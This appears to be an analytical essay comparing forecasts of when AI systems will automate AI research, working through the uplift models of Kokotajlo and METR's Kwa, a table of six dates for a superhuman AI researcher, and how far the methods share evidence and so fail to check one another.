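The dates are for a scenario in which companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, in part because the full model lets AI automate every coding task. Uplift then grows faster than exponentially as AI takes over the last tasks.

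The medians are about two years apart, but the 90th percentiles differ by four decades. Lifland again moved the model's dates later to allow for what the model might miss. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. One of Halstead's concerns was that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill. Uplift would then stop following its trend, and extrapolating uplift instead of horizons does not rule this out.

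### Kwa's model of automated research

METR's simpler model forecasts f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumed that this share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. If AI does its share almost instantly, the same staff gets 1/(1 − f) times as much done, by Amdahl's law. Subtracting 1 gives

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen task. On Kwa's S-curve, these odds double each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. So as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially, as in Kokotajlo's calculation. The two models use versions of the same curve, but Kwa's uplift covers all research work and is measured in extra researchers, while Kokotajlo's is the speed of coding.

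The two forecasts also have nearly the same starting point. Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. If the share starts in the middle of that range and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, uplift reaches about 2x by August. But in the middle of Kwa's range for the speed of automation, (uplift − 1) takes about nine months to double. Across the full range, the doubling time is about five to 14 months, which puts Kokotajlo's estimate at the fast end.

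Kwa's milestone of automating 99% of tasks is also more demanding, because it corresponds to an uplift of 100x, compared with Kokotajlo's threshold of 20x. Raising Kokotajlo's threshold to 100x moves the date from May 2028 to May 2029. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to nine then moves it to autumn 2031. Kwa's published median of 2032 also includes other effects, such as much slower growth in compute and staff after 2029 and faster progress with AI's help.

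In Kwa's tests, the speed of automation and diminishing returns to software research moved the date most. Both would have to be unfavourable to push the median past 2036. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is stronger than the inputs justify. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, described its values as educated guesses and doubted that anyone could test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

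Later evidence favours a faster version of the model. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated the effect of coding agents on researchers from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that the agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. If doubling a researcher's speed is worth quadrupling the staff, as Tadepalli assumes, a gain that large would put Anthropic more than a year ahead of the middle of Kwa's February range.

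METR's November finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast would have a larger effect. If the logarithm of effective compute is growing twice as fast, the nine-month doubling time falls to between four and five months, and the simplified calculation gives 99% automation in spring 2029. Kwa and Kokotajlo would then disagree mainly about the threshold. But the date depends on the faster pace continuing, and it would not continue if Anthropic's recent gains came from a single jump.

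### Six dates for the superhuman AI researcher

In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast the superhuman AI researcher with several simple extrapolations as well as their main model.

| Method | What it uses | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Speedups that employees report | Mid-2028 |
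| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | How much each point on the capabilities index adds to the research speedup | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a 1.7× speedup | February 2027 |

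The research-taste method gives September or July, depending on whether it accounts for uncertainty in the inputs. Some evidence on taste came from P-Zero Research, an evaluator outside Anthropic. Before the August update, it had shared preliminary results, unpublished at the time, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research judgements that could be verified.

The method based on capability points gives December if the employees' reports are accurate, and July if, contrary to those reports, AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. The second date is earlier because the whole speedup would then have happened within 12 months, so it would be growing faster.

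To get the earliest date, the forecasters ran their existing model and kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September, so little improvement was left before the milestone. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2x speedup in May, because most simulations that matched only the November figure had been accelerating more steeply.

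February 2027 deserves less weight than the other dates. Very few of the simulations reached a 1.7x speedup by November, so the result depends on unusual runs. Those runs reached the speedup in whatever way the model allows, such as through unusually good research taste. If the real speedup came mostly from faster coding or more chips for experiments, keeping only those runs selects the wrong futures. The forecasters examined several explanations for why their model failed to predict the speedup but reached no strong conclusion.

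The forecasters expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would also outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Agreement among three methods had made them more confident, but a single report had outweighed that agreement three months later.

### How independent are the methods?

The November methods share most of their evidence. The research-taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the main model, and both depend on METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic. Labour uplift uses Anthropic employees' self-reports, and the automation levels also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its index exaggerates recent gains, most of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

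Suppose each of the six methods has a typical error of 12 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the six dates would have a typical error of five months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would have a typical error of 11 months, hardly better than that of a single method.

The forecasters also consult one another. Kokotajlo drew on the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt for his August inputs. Cotra, who extrapolated from the same METR report, had help with the modelling from Greenblatt and comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland. These discussions can remove mistakes, but they also make agreement between the forecasts weaker evidence that the forecasts are right.

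OpenAI's internal success rates, which Naam uses against the forecasts, allow a rough check with another company's data. Kwa's formula uses the odds that AI can do a task as a measure of uplift, so growth in those odds can approximate growth in (uplift − 1). Agents completed 13% of tasks of four to eight hours without intervention in March and 35% in October. The odds therefore rose 3.6-fold in seven months, doubling every 3.8 months. An uplift of 20x corresponds to a 95% success rate, which the trend reaches in mid-2028. Using tasks of two to four hours also gives mid-2028.

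The match with Kokotajlo's May 2028 is partly luck. Some requests may be impossible, and the work that agents still fail at may take people far more than 5% of their time. Both would make the true date later. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, which could move the date in either direction. Still, the calculation shows that low success rates inside companies are compatible with a fairly early date if those rates keep improving this quickly.

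The toy model's 2027 date depends heavily on a software-only singularity. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report makes this more likely, but that it "could still go either way". Davidson moved strongly towards earlier automation of AI research because each gain in capability had evidently added more research labour than expected. The report is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute eventually limits progress to several times today's pace.

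From the same evidence, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also thought many people were reacting to METR's report because they had ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal progress.
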